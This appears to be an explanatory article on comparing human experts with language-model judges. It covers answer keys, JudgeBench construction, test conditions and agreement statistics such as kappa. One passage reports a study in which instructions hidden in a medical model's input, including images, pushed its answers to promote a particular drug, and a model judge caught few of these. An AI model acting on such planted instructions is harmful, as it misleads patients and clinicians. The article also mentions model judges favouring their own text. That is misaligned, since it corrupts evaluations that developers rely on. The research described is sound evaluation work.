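# Human experts versus language-model judges on questions with known answers

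## What the comparison is and what counts as a known answer

Developers who want to know whether a language model has answered a question well can ask a person or another language model. In these comparisons, an expert is a person with professional training in the subject of the question, such as a physician for a medical question or a software engineer for a programming one. A model judge, also called a model grader or an "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that evaluates a response. When the question has a known answer, a tester can use an answer key, which records the correct answer or verdict, to count how often the expert and the model judge are each right.

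*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) adapts one such item from a medical board examination. A 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game and regains consciousness after resuscitation. He has a prominent A wave in the jugular pulse, a double apical impulse, a fourth heart sound and no murmur. According to the key, the diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The judges received a text that instead gave aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Two physicians who had not seen the key both corrected the diagnosis to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, as did GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI models of 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the same period, correctly reported an error but put it in the wrong place. It kept aortic stenosis and objected to the missing murmur,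 because aortic stenosis usually produces one.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key, while agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, whether or not either is right. In another item from the same collection, two judges agreed and were both wrong. A 50-year-old woman has fatigue, heartburn, pale skin and a low blood count. In the text, she is tested for hidden blood in the stool, but the keyed answer is referral for an endoscopy. One physician and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both passed the text as correct. The other physician reported an error, but wanted a test for human papillomavirus to follow up an old cervical biopsy. The OpenAI models rewrote correct sentences about her pulse or her iron supplements.

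### Preference labels and why developers pay experts for them

A preference label records which of two responses a rater judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to give higher scores to the responses raters preferred. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

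The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores s:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. If each language model gets a score instead of each response, the same formula turns thousands of pairwise choices into a ranking of models, so the labels can be used for evaluation as well as training.

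*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) ranked models this way from 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who did not know which model had written which response. The clinicians also scored responses for accuracy and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-OSS 120B came first in the preference ranking, although 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were −1 or lower, the highest rate in the table. Llama 3.3 70B came second to last in the ranking, with a rate of 6.8%. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these rates do not show which model is safer. But they suggest that a clinician's choice of the "better" response depends on correctness and on other qualities, such as length and clarity, and a label that records only the choice does not show how much each one counted.

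Almost anyone can supply labels for easy questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers become unreliable when they have to check code or an intricate proof under time pressure, because they tend to favour the response that looks more plausible or is longer. A model trained on their labels would learn to write convincing proofs whether or not the proofs were correct. This is the argument for paying physicians, mathematicians and engineers instead, but it assumes that their verdicts on these questions are more accurate than those of a far less expensive model judge.

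### Three judging tasks

People say a model is "judging" when it does any of three different jobs, and doing one well is weak evidence that it will do the others well.

To produce preference labels, a judge chooses between two responses without a reference answer. It has to work out from its own knowledge which is right, and the responses can mislead it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 two responses to a question about the total price of five novels at $20, three histories at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. One response said $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 endorsed $295. Its verdict correctly listed the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90 but added them up wrongly. When asked to solve the problem separately, it correctly answered $280. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged with the responses in both orders,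 GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate step and was then shown its own solution as a reference. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the drop from 14 to 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

Judging with a reference means giving a verdict with the correct answer in view, so the judge only needs to recognise that answer in other words. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs human markers to accept a response that means the same as the reference answer, even if it adds true but superfluous detail, and to reject "December" where the reference is "December 20". Some medical knowledge still helps. In one MEDEC item, the reference diagnosis is Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and a physician and several models answered X-linked agammaglobulinemia. These are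 two names for the same disease, but a program that compared strings would have marked all those answers wrong.

Current models compare answers with a reference very well when the reference is complete. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, tested GPT-5 mini as a judge on 128,613 responses to closed questions. The judge's verdict matched a mechanical string comparison on 97.9% of them. One of the researchers, who was not a clinician, reviewed 150 of the mismatches and agreed with the judge on 91.3%. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked an expert to review 50 verdicts by Claude Sonnet 5 on free-text answers to medical examination questions. The expert accepted 49 and called one borderline because the judge had passed "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. Results get worse when the reference is only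 one of several acceptable answers. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), which used such questions, the model judge and six medical experts reached a kappa of 0.649 (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1).

Another task is to find an error in a single text, without being told where to look or whether there is an error at all. Ben Abacha and colleagues asked physicians to decide whether a clinical text contained an error, identify the sentence, and write a correction. Just under half of the test texts had no error, so a judge that flagged every text would have scored about 51%. The task is more like proofreading a medical record than choosing between two responses, as a paid rater does. Its results bear on preference labels only if someone who can spot a wrong diagnosis in a note can also spot it in one of two competing answers.

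### Kinds of answer key

When an answer key comes from the same profession as the people being tested, the test is partly circular. A key is independent to the extent that it does not depend on the opinion of the kind of expert being tested.

Executed tests and checked calculations depend least on opinion. A program either returns the required output or doesn't, and the books cost $280 whatever a mathematician thinks of the response. People write the tests, and careless tests can let a faulty program through, but the mark doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the particular response.

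Inserted errors differ in how much the key depends on expert judgment, as the two parts of MEDEC show. For the larger part, annotators with medical backgrounds started from examination questions. One question describes a newborn with signs of a broken collarbone. The options include surgical fixation and physical therapy, and the keyed answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt. The annotators wrote the keyed answer into the case to make a correct text, or another option to make a text with an error. The location of the error is then certain, but whether it is an error still depends on the examiners. In the case of the woman with the low blood count, a physician might defend a stool test as reasonable even if endoscopy is better. For the other part, four medical students altered 244 of 488 real notes from three hospital systems of the University of Washington, and each alteration had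 to contradict at least two other places in the same note. The note itself therefore contains evidence against the altered words, which makes the key closer to independent of expert judgment. However, a real note may already have contained a mistake, and a judge who found it would lose a mark.

Examination keys rest entirely on expert opinion, though many people have had occasion to challenge it. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a model audit the keys of four widely used medical question sets, concentrating on questions that looked suspicious. All twelve of their main models had missed 107 questions, and the audit flagged 65 of these. Of the flagged questions, 18 had keys that looked wrong, one had a key that looked outdated, 22 seemed to have another acceptable answer, and 24 were ambiguous. Among 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, the audit flagged none. These flags are a model's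 suspicions, released for clinicians to review, and they come from the hardest questions in the sets, so they give no error rate for examination keys in general. But a comparison between strong judges depends on these hard questions, because all the judges get the easy ones right.

Panel verdicts depend entirely on expert opinion. A few experts judge each response, and a further review, called adjudication, settles the items on which they disagree. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical test HealthBench, shows how much adjudication can matter. Two physicians who judged the same 911 items matched each other at a balanced F1 of 0.756, where 1 is a perfect match, but scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated key. One would expect these higher scores if the key was based on their own verdicts. A third physician who had no part in making the key would not have this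 advantage, and would be marked down for seeing something the panel had missed.

### How the question arose

Interest in comparing people with model judges largely began with a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings of chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, then collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the human raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. On the follow-up questions, including ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 66% of the time,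 and the human raters agreed with one another 67% of the time.

People remember the figures that exclude ties, which make both GPT-4 and the human raters look better than they should. Leaving out ties, along with cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the responses swapped places, cut the comparisons between GPT-4 and the raters from 1,343 to 859. Zheng and colleagues called the raters "expert-level", but they were not experts in the sense used here, since most were graduate students who judged randomly drawn questions regardless of what they had studied. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 could have been right or just persuasive in those cases, and there is no way to tell which without an answer key.

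Zheng and colleagues claimed only that a model judge can approximate human preferences, and the evidence for that is good. The same figures are misleading when used as a measure of correctness. Tan and colleagues (2024) objected that such work assumes human annotators judge objectively and make no mistakes, which they thought was safe to assume for simple problems but not for hard ones. They built JudgeBench to try to avoid that assumption. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotations in 20 datasets and warned that people and models may agree because they share biases, in which case the human annotators need validating too. They also found that on graded ratings every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts, so high agreement with ordinary raters is a poor guide to how a model judge would compare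 with a specialist. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that judges trained on human ratings pick up the raters' inconsistencies.

Researchers have not settled on a remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of medical second opinions, keeps physicians as the primary reference and requires a model judge to be validated against them separately on each criterion, but it takes the physicians' reliability for granted. Researchers also still use agreement with experts to justify relying on model judges. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge reached a kappa of 0.82 with the combined verdict of five experts on validity, while pairs of experts reached between 0.82 and 0.91 with each other. The researchers took this and similar figures as support for using model judges on the whole benchmark. They may well be right, but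 the figures would look the same if the judge and the experts shared a misconception.

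## Building the test: questions with a key and equal conditions

To compare experts with model judges, a tester needs responses that are definitely right or wrong but still able to fool a good judge. JudgeBench is a useful example because Tan and colleagues describe each step they took to build it and tested one of its main weaknesses themselves.

### JudgeBench step by step

Tan and colleagues started with questions that a program can mark. They took knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. They took reasoning and mathematics questions from LiveBench, which includes logic puzzles and competition problems, and programming questions from LiveCodeBench, which collects tasks from coding contests.

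To build the test, researchers had one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times, and a program marked the responses. They discarded any question whose responses were all right or all wrong. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 from each of 14 disciplines, only 347 remained. For each remaining question, they paired a right response with a wrong one. They reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also have trouble telling its right responses from its wrong ones.

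Marking programs can also make mistakes. One question asks which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right. GPT-4o correctly chose the left lateral pterygoid, option I, but it was supposed to write the letter five times and wrote "IIIIi". The program found no valid answer and marked the response wrong. If this response had been used in a pair, a judge could have lost a point for recognising the right muscle, or gained one just for noticing the slip. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check the responses against the correct option, and discarded any that it and the program marked differently. The two gave the same mark to 97.7% of 7,000 GPT-4o responses to MMLU-Pro questions.

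Many model judges favour the response in a particular position, so each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A judge earns the point by choosing the right response both times, or by choosing it once and calling a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as errors. A judge that picked randomly between the two responses each time would score only 25%, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. Random guessing would score 50% only if the judge guessed once per pair and kept that guess after the swap. Tan and colleagues' description of GPT-4o's 50.9% with a bare prompt as no better than random guessing therefore holds only for that kind of guessing.

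The finished set has 350 pairs. Tan and colleagues also built a second set of 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Category | Source of questions | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
| Total | | 350 | 270 |

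The JudgeBench appendix lists 46 mathematics pairs for GPT-4o, but the categories add up to the total of 350 only if that number is 56. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) also count 56 in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*. To check whether such small categories are adequate, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge part from 154 pairs to 770. Six models kept their ranks, but GPT-4o's score fell from 50.7% to 46.5%. The set is therefore better for ranking judges than for measuring a gap of a few points between a model and an expert.

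Tan and colleagues report no score for experts or anyone else on these pairs. They argue plausibly that people find such pairs hard to judge, but they did not test this, and a high score on JudgeBench does not show that a model judges better than a specialist. An expert baseline would be awkward to collect because the knowledge part has 11 pairs from each of 14 disciplines, including physics, chemistry and law, and would need many kinds of specialist. The two showings would also need a different arrangement, because a chemist who sees a pair again an hour later may remember the earlier choice. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, suggest balancing or randomising the order of items across participants to control these carry-over effects.

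The best judge in Tan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, report 93.1% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The two results are not directly comparable because Li, Miao and colleagues showed each pair in only one order for this figure, which is more lenient. But GPT-6 Astra was the most stable of their judges when they reversed the order, which suggests that most of the improvement is real. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each missed only 24 pairs, which leaves little room for a stronger judge, human or machine, to score higher.

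### Why one model writes both responses

If several models had written the responses, judges could have taken shortcuts. A weak model's mistakes might be obvious, each model has a recognisable style, and model judges tend to favour their own text. Responses from a single model look much more alike. In JudgeBench, correct responses average 562 tokens (words or parts of words) and incorrect ones 561.

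Weaker judges benefit most from this precaution. Li and colleagues tested JEV, an inexpensive commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no reasoning, on RM-Bench, a set in which the same answers appear in several writing styles. JEV was right on 85.4% of pairs when both answers had the same style, and on 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

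The filter biases the test against the model that wrote the pairs, because it keeps exactly those questions on which that model is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. This 19.5-point gap overstates the bias, however, since Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general. GPT-4o also scored lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), although the bias should have had the opposite effect.

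Comparing the two judges with each other removes most of this difference in difficulty. Claude led GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed it by 9.1 points on Claude's pairs. This swing of about 17 points combines each model's handicap on its own pairs. If the two handicaps are roughly equal, each is about 8 points, which is enough to change the result of a close comparison with an expert.

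The filter may also disadvantage the expert. It discards questions that the writing model got wrong on every attempt, and these probably include many on which a specialist has knowledge that the model lacks.

### Inserted errors and examination questions

JudgeBench asks the expert or model to choose between two responses. Other tests insert errors into a single text, such as a clinical note in MEDEC or a scientific abstract, for the expert or model to find. Testers can create thousands of these errors. *Tricky²* (2026), which uses OpenAI models to add bugs to programs, acknowledges that naturally occurring model errors would be more realistic. The researchers could not collect them at scale because it is often unclear who or what wrote a piece of code and many codebases are closed.

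Inserted errors can be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two on 42 hardware designs, each with a correct version, a version containing a real bug from a code-writing model, and a version with one automatic alteration, such as a swapped operator. Twelve model judges reviewed one version at a time. In 504 reviews of each kind, they missed the real bug 28 times and the inserted bug 9 times. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is a single visible change, whereas a model's own bug sits inside code that looks right throughout. Using inserted bugs therefore made the judges look better at catching faults, but it barely changed how often they wrongly rejected correct versions (22% and 21% in the two conditions).

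Prose has a similar problem. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into scientific papers, and every automated review system did worse on real mistakes than on these. Unnatural wording may have made the contradictions easier to spot, although real mistakes may also be harder for other reasons. In early trials for *FLAWS* (2025), models told to insert errors into papers sometimes produced superficial or stylistic ones. The researchers changed the instructions to require a conceptual flaw that fits the surrounding text and that a reader can detect from the text alone. The last condition makes the key fairer, but it rules out errors that only a specialist would notice, such as a plausible value that contradicts everything published elsewhere. Such a test probably favours patient readers, including models, over specialists.

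A judge can also get credit for a lucky guess. In Mahmud's main set, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. A tester can reduce this problem by making the judge locate or explain the error. *RankJudge* (2026) pairs two conversations, one deliberately made worse, and uses a strict joint criterion to separate correct judgments from lucky guesses.

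Reusing examination questions takes the least work, since the key already exists and candidates' scores often do too. However, an examination tests whether someone can answer a question, which is only indirect evidence of how well they can judge another person's answer. Tan and colleagues did find that a model's overall accuracy is similar for answering and judging.

The greater danger is that the model was trained on the questions and their answers. It can then pick the response that ends in the memorized answer without checking the reasoning, and if the key is wrong, it still gets credit for matching it. Tan and colleagues suspect that this explains scores of up to 97% on the mathematics and coding parts of RewardBench, an older set, because many developers train reward models on some of the same material. JudgeBench has some of the same risk, since 154 of its pairs use published exam questions.

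LiveBench reduces the danger by releasing new questions every month. A tester can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which tests models on problems from programming contests, made this comparison and found no notable change around the cutoff for any model.

Ready-made sets can contain easy cues as well. JEV and GPT-6 Astra both scored between 99% and 100% on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, whose bugs are visible in the text. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, where a judge has to trace what the program does, JEV scored 21.4 points lower than GPT-6 Astra. A tester who used only the code-repair pairs would have called the two judges equal.

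### Conditions that decide who wins

A fair comparison of experts and models requires equal test conditions as well as a good key. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's distinction between performance, which a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. A low score may reflect how someone took the test rather than what they can do.

Cowley and colleagues recommend giving humans and models the same items, or at least items of matching type and difficulty. The format should match too. Most of Mahmud's models were more reliable when picking the correct design from two versions side by side than when classifying each version separately, so a model that sees pairs has an advantage over an expert who sees single texts.

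Short time limits favour the model. In *ALE-Bench*, models generally did better against human contestants in short contests than in long ones. The contestants were writing programs, not judging them, but an expert given two minutes to check a proof is likely to be at a similar disadvantage. Long sessions can also favour the model, because people tire. People may also improve with practice, whereas *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports neither fatigue nor practice effects in language models.

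**Search and tools.** Experts look things up in their ordinary work, so a closed-book test favours the model, which was trained on far more text than anyone can remember. Access to search helps whichever side has it, and some tools remove the need for judgment. For example, a judge who can run a program against its tests doesn't have to work out whether the program is correct. Mahmud therefore gave the model judges no simulator.

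Seeing the correct answer gives a judge, human or model, an advantage, so a model that received the reference can't fairly be compared with an expert who had only the question and the response. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes giving the model the reference as the standard procedure. Li and colleagues found that three model judges matched 69% to 70% of human labels on summaries when they had the source document, but only 53.5% to 56%, close to chance, on general responses without a reference. The two sets differ in other ways, so the missing reference may not explain the whole gap.

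Questions from many fields favour the model because no expert knows them all, so a test is fairer to experts when the questions come from their own field. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), a study of answers about high-temperature superconductivity, used a panel of specialists because its researchers thought only people with deep experience of the subject could grade the answers accurately. A general physicist might have missed the same errors that the models missed.

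In *Artificial Effort*, offering a model money in the prompt had no detectable effect on its accuracy, but an expert's effort may well depend on pay. Low rates therefore probably favour the model, as does a flat fee per verdict, which rewards speed. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot to check that the pay is fair and the work is no more demanding than expected.

**Number of experts.** Cowley and colleagues describe a claim that an image classifier had outperformed humans, when the study had used a single human annotator. One weak expert can make any model look good. The way a tester combines several experts also matters. Suppose that each expert is right on 80% of items and that their errors are independent. The average expert scores 80%, but a majority of three is right with probability

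0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. If the tester gives credit whenever at least one of two experts is right, the score is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Real experts share some errors, so the gains would usually be smaller. But "the experts" can mean any of these figures, and the model should get the same treatment. Repeated attempts may help a model less. Mahmud took five verdicts from each of three models and used the majority, which left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, because the five were identical on more than 93% of items.

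**Blinding.** The superconductivity panel did not know which system had written which answer. An expert who knows may mark down a model they distrust or let errors pass from one they admire. Blinding also matters when settling disputed items. In Li and colleagues' study, one team member reviewed these without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. This keeps the reviewer from favouring either side, though a single reviewer can still be wrong. To avoid similar bias, Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as the human participants.

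**Prompt and reasoning budget.** A poor set-up for the model favours the expert. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a prompt that allowed no explanation and 56.6% when Tan and colleagues had it write its own answer before judging. o3-mini's score rose from 70.6% to 80.9% as they raised its reasoning setting from low to high. The largest effect was in Mahmud's tests, where GPT-4.1 classified 70% of designs correctly when it gave its verdict first and 86% when it traced the logic before deciding. But trying many set-ups and reporting the best one favours the model. Mahmud's best trio of models scored 98.2% when chosen from results on the same items, but 97.4% when chosen from results on other items.

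*TasteVal* (2026) comes close to equal conditions, although it tests research rather than judging. Its organisers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. People and models then had the same computing budget, time and coding assistant, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which favours the experts. Few tests of judging put this much money and effort into the human side, and a model's victory is less informative when the experts were hurried and unprepared.

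### Checklist for a claim that a model beat experts

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that physicians with a median of 12 years' experience correctly diagnosed 20% of a set of cases, while a system that coordinates language models reached 79.9%.

- Did anyone test the experts? *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) uses experts' existing labels as the key and recruits no new experts. The original experts are right by definition in such a study, so no model can beat them.
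- Was the task judging? The physicians and the system had to reach a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Their scores are weak evidence about which of them would better recognise a wrong diagnosis in somebody else's response.
- Where did the key come from, and could the model have seen it? Look for the dates of the questions and of the model's training data. If the errors are inserted, look for a comparison with real ones.
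- Who were the experts? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, requires their number, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. Twelve years' experience establishes seniority, but a cardiologist with 12 years' experience may still do badly on a rare skin disease.
- What could each side use, and for how long? *STREAM* also asks for any important differences between the human and model tests. In the diagnosis study, the system's 79.9% cost $2,397 per case and the physicians' 20% cost $2,963, so higher spending does not explain the gap. Different access to reference works could explain part of it.
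- Which version of the model won? The same diagnostic system reached 85.5% at $7,184 per case. Check whether the researchers fixed the prompt, reasoning budget and number of attempts before they saw the scores.
- How much did the results vary? *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) complains that researchers often overlook variation in a model's output. Differences among the experts matter as well, since the best of them may have beaten the model even if the average did not.
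- How serious were the errors? The same paper criticises scoring that records only right or wrong. A judge who passes a fatal dose loses no more under such scoring than one who passes a harmless slip.

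## Scoring experts and models, and what agreement shows

Two judges with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes: one may pass wrong responses while the other rejects right ones. To see the difference, a tester counts each kind of verdict against the key. Suppose that a judge, either an expert or a model, reviews 100 responses, 20 of which are wrong:

| | Wrong according to the key | Right according to the key | Total |
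|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects | a = 15 | b = 10 | 25 |
| Judge accepts | c = 5 | d = 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This judge's accuracy is 85%, but a judge that accepted all 100 responses without reading them would reach 80%. Other measures distinguish the two judges more clearly.

| Measure | Formula | This judge | Judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 85% | 80% |
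| Sensitivity | a / (a + c) | 75% | 0% |
| Specificity | d / (b + d) | 87.5% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 81% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | ½ × [2a / (2a + b + c) + 2d / (2d + b + c)] | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) | 0.57 | 0 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong responses that the judge rejects, and specificity is the share of right responses that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, however often that verdict is correct. An F1 score for rejections combines the share of the judge's rejections that are correct (15 of 25) with the share of wrong responses that it rejects (15 of 20). The result is 0.67 for rejections, and the same calculation gives 0.90 for acceptances. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

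Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e. The judge rejects 25% of the responses and the key marks 20% as wrong, so they would agree by chance on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65% of them. They actually agree on 85%, which is 20 of the 35 points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.57. By the usual convention, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". When researchers have no key, they also calculate kappa between two judges, which measures the judges' agreement but not their accuracy.

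Correlation is a weaker measure, because a judge can rank responses as people do and still give them the wrong marks. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that scores systematically 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores might correlate with theirs at 0.95 while kappa was only 0.45. The researchers compared 54 models with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers, with the reference answer in view. Of these models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, but only 27 also had a kappa close to or above the annotators' own. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, had the highest correlation (0.880), and GPT-5 Chat came 33rd (0.809). The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at recognising a correct answer. The models may simply differ in when they give partial credit.

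The two-order rule that Tan and colleagues used in JudgeBench can lower the scores of good judges as well as guessers. A guesser scores 25% by guessing afresh at each showing and 50% by keeping the first guess. Leaving ties aside, a judge that is right on 80% of single showings scores 64% if its mistakes in the two orders are independent, and 80% if it makes them on the same pairs. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls testing in both orders standard practice. However, if an expert saw each pair only once, a tester should compare the expert's score with the model's average accuracy over single showings, because the two-order score would put the model at a disadvantage.

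### Kappa when one verdict is rare

Suppose two judges disagree on 18 of 100 responses. If each rejects half the responses, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. If each rejects only 15 responses, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to 0.29. The judges disagree equally often in both cases, but by the usual labels their agreement drops from "substantial" to "fair".

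In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the input to a medical model and had a model judge look for signs of manipulation in its answers. Two physicians then reviewed 234 of the answers. One agreed with the model judge on 81.6% of them, with a kappa of only 0.36, and the other on 82.1%, with a kappa of only 0.26. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the rarity of flagged answers, not to genuine disagreement.

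Rarity explains only part of the result. The physicians agreed with each other on 93.6% of the same answers, with a kappa of 0.78. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement (P_e) gives about 71% between the physicians, and 71% and 76% between each of them and the model judge. Chance agreement was therefore similar for all three pairs, and the kappas differ mainly because the physicians disagreed with the judge about three times as often as with each other. Many of these disagreements were over answers about medical images in which a hidden instruction promoted a particular drug. For the two ways of delivering the instruction, the physicians flagged an average of 87% and 74% of the manipulated answers, while the judge flagged 53% and 21%. The 82% agreement does not reveal the judge's poor sensitivity on these answers.

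Kappa can also reverse a ranking based on raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the JudgeBench key on 96.4% of items with a kappa of 0.841, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 95.6% with a kappa of 0.875. These figures imply chance agreement of 77% for Gemini and 65% for Claude. Two judges this accurate should have nearly the same chance agreement on the same items, so the figures probably cover different sets of verdicts. Readers can check this when a tester publishes the table of counts.

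### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between two judges does depend on how accurate they are. Suppose that each item has two possible verdicts, that one judge is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and that their errors are independent. The judges agree when both are right, which has probability pq, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Two wrong judges must agree because there is only one wrong verdict to give. Their total agreement is therefore

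A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items. If both are right 70% of the time, they agree on only 58%.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) developed a method for generating research ideas. An automated system carried out the ideas and wrote reports, and GPT-5.5 judged which of two reports was better. To check this judge, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. The researchers conclude that the model judge follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

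The formula seems to support a much stronger conclusion. If all the experts are equally accurate, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58, so p = 0.70

0.70q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.68, so q = 0.95

The experts would be right 70% of the time and the model judge 95%. These rates also fit the majority result. If five experts judged independently, their majority verdict would be right on 84% of pairs, and the model judge would match that verdict on 80% of all pairs.

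However, the study had no answer key, and one report may not be objectively better than another. The equations also have a second solution, in which the experts are right 30% of the time and the judge 5%. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, because reversing everyone's verdicts doesn't change who agrees with whom. One would normally dismiss the second solution, but it becomes plausible if, for example, most people and the model favour the more confident of two reports and that report is usually wrong.

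Shared errors could also produce the result without an exceptional judge. If the model judge and an expert are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are both right on 49% of items and both wrong on 9%. If their errors instead overlap so that they are both wrong on 14%, they are both right on 54% and agree on 68%, as in the study. With accuracy fixed, each additional point of shared error adds two points of agreement. The experts could also share errors with one another, in which case 58% agreement would imply that they were less than 70% accurate.

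Even with independent errors, ten pairs are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement with the experts runs from 54% to 80%. If the experts are right 70% of the time, 54% agreement implies a judge accuracy of 60%, and 70% agreement implies a perfect judge. Higher agreement is impossible under these assumptions, so the interval allows almost any judge accuracy above 60%. The experts' 58% agreement with each other is also uncertain. If their true rate of agreement were 62.5%, they would be right 75% of the time and the judge 86%. If it were 68%, the judge would have no advantage, because it and the experts would all be right 80% of the time.

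### One expert or a panel

Three experts who are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority verdict with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

A model that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any one of three experts who are each right 75% of the time, but less accurate than their majority vote if they judge independently. With five such experts, the majority would be right 90% of the time. But if the three experts always gave the same verdict on 47% of the items and judged independently on the rest, with each expert still 75% accurate on both groups of items, their majority would be right only 80% of the time, the same as the model.

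The right comparison depends on what the model would replace. A developer who buys one expert label per item should compare the model with one expert. A developer who buys three labels and takes the majority should compare it with the panel of three experts and count the cost of all three labels.

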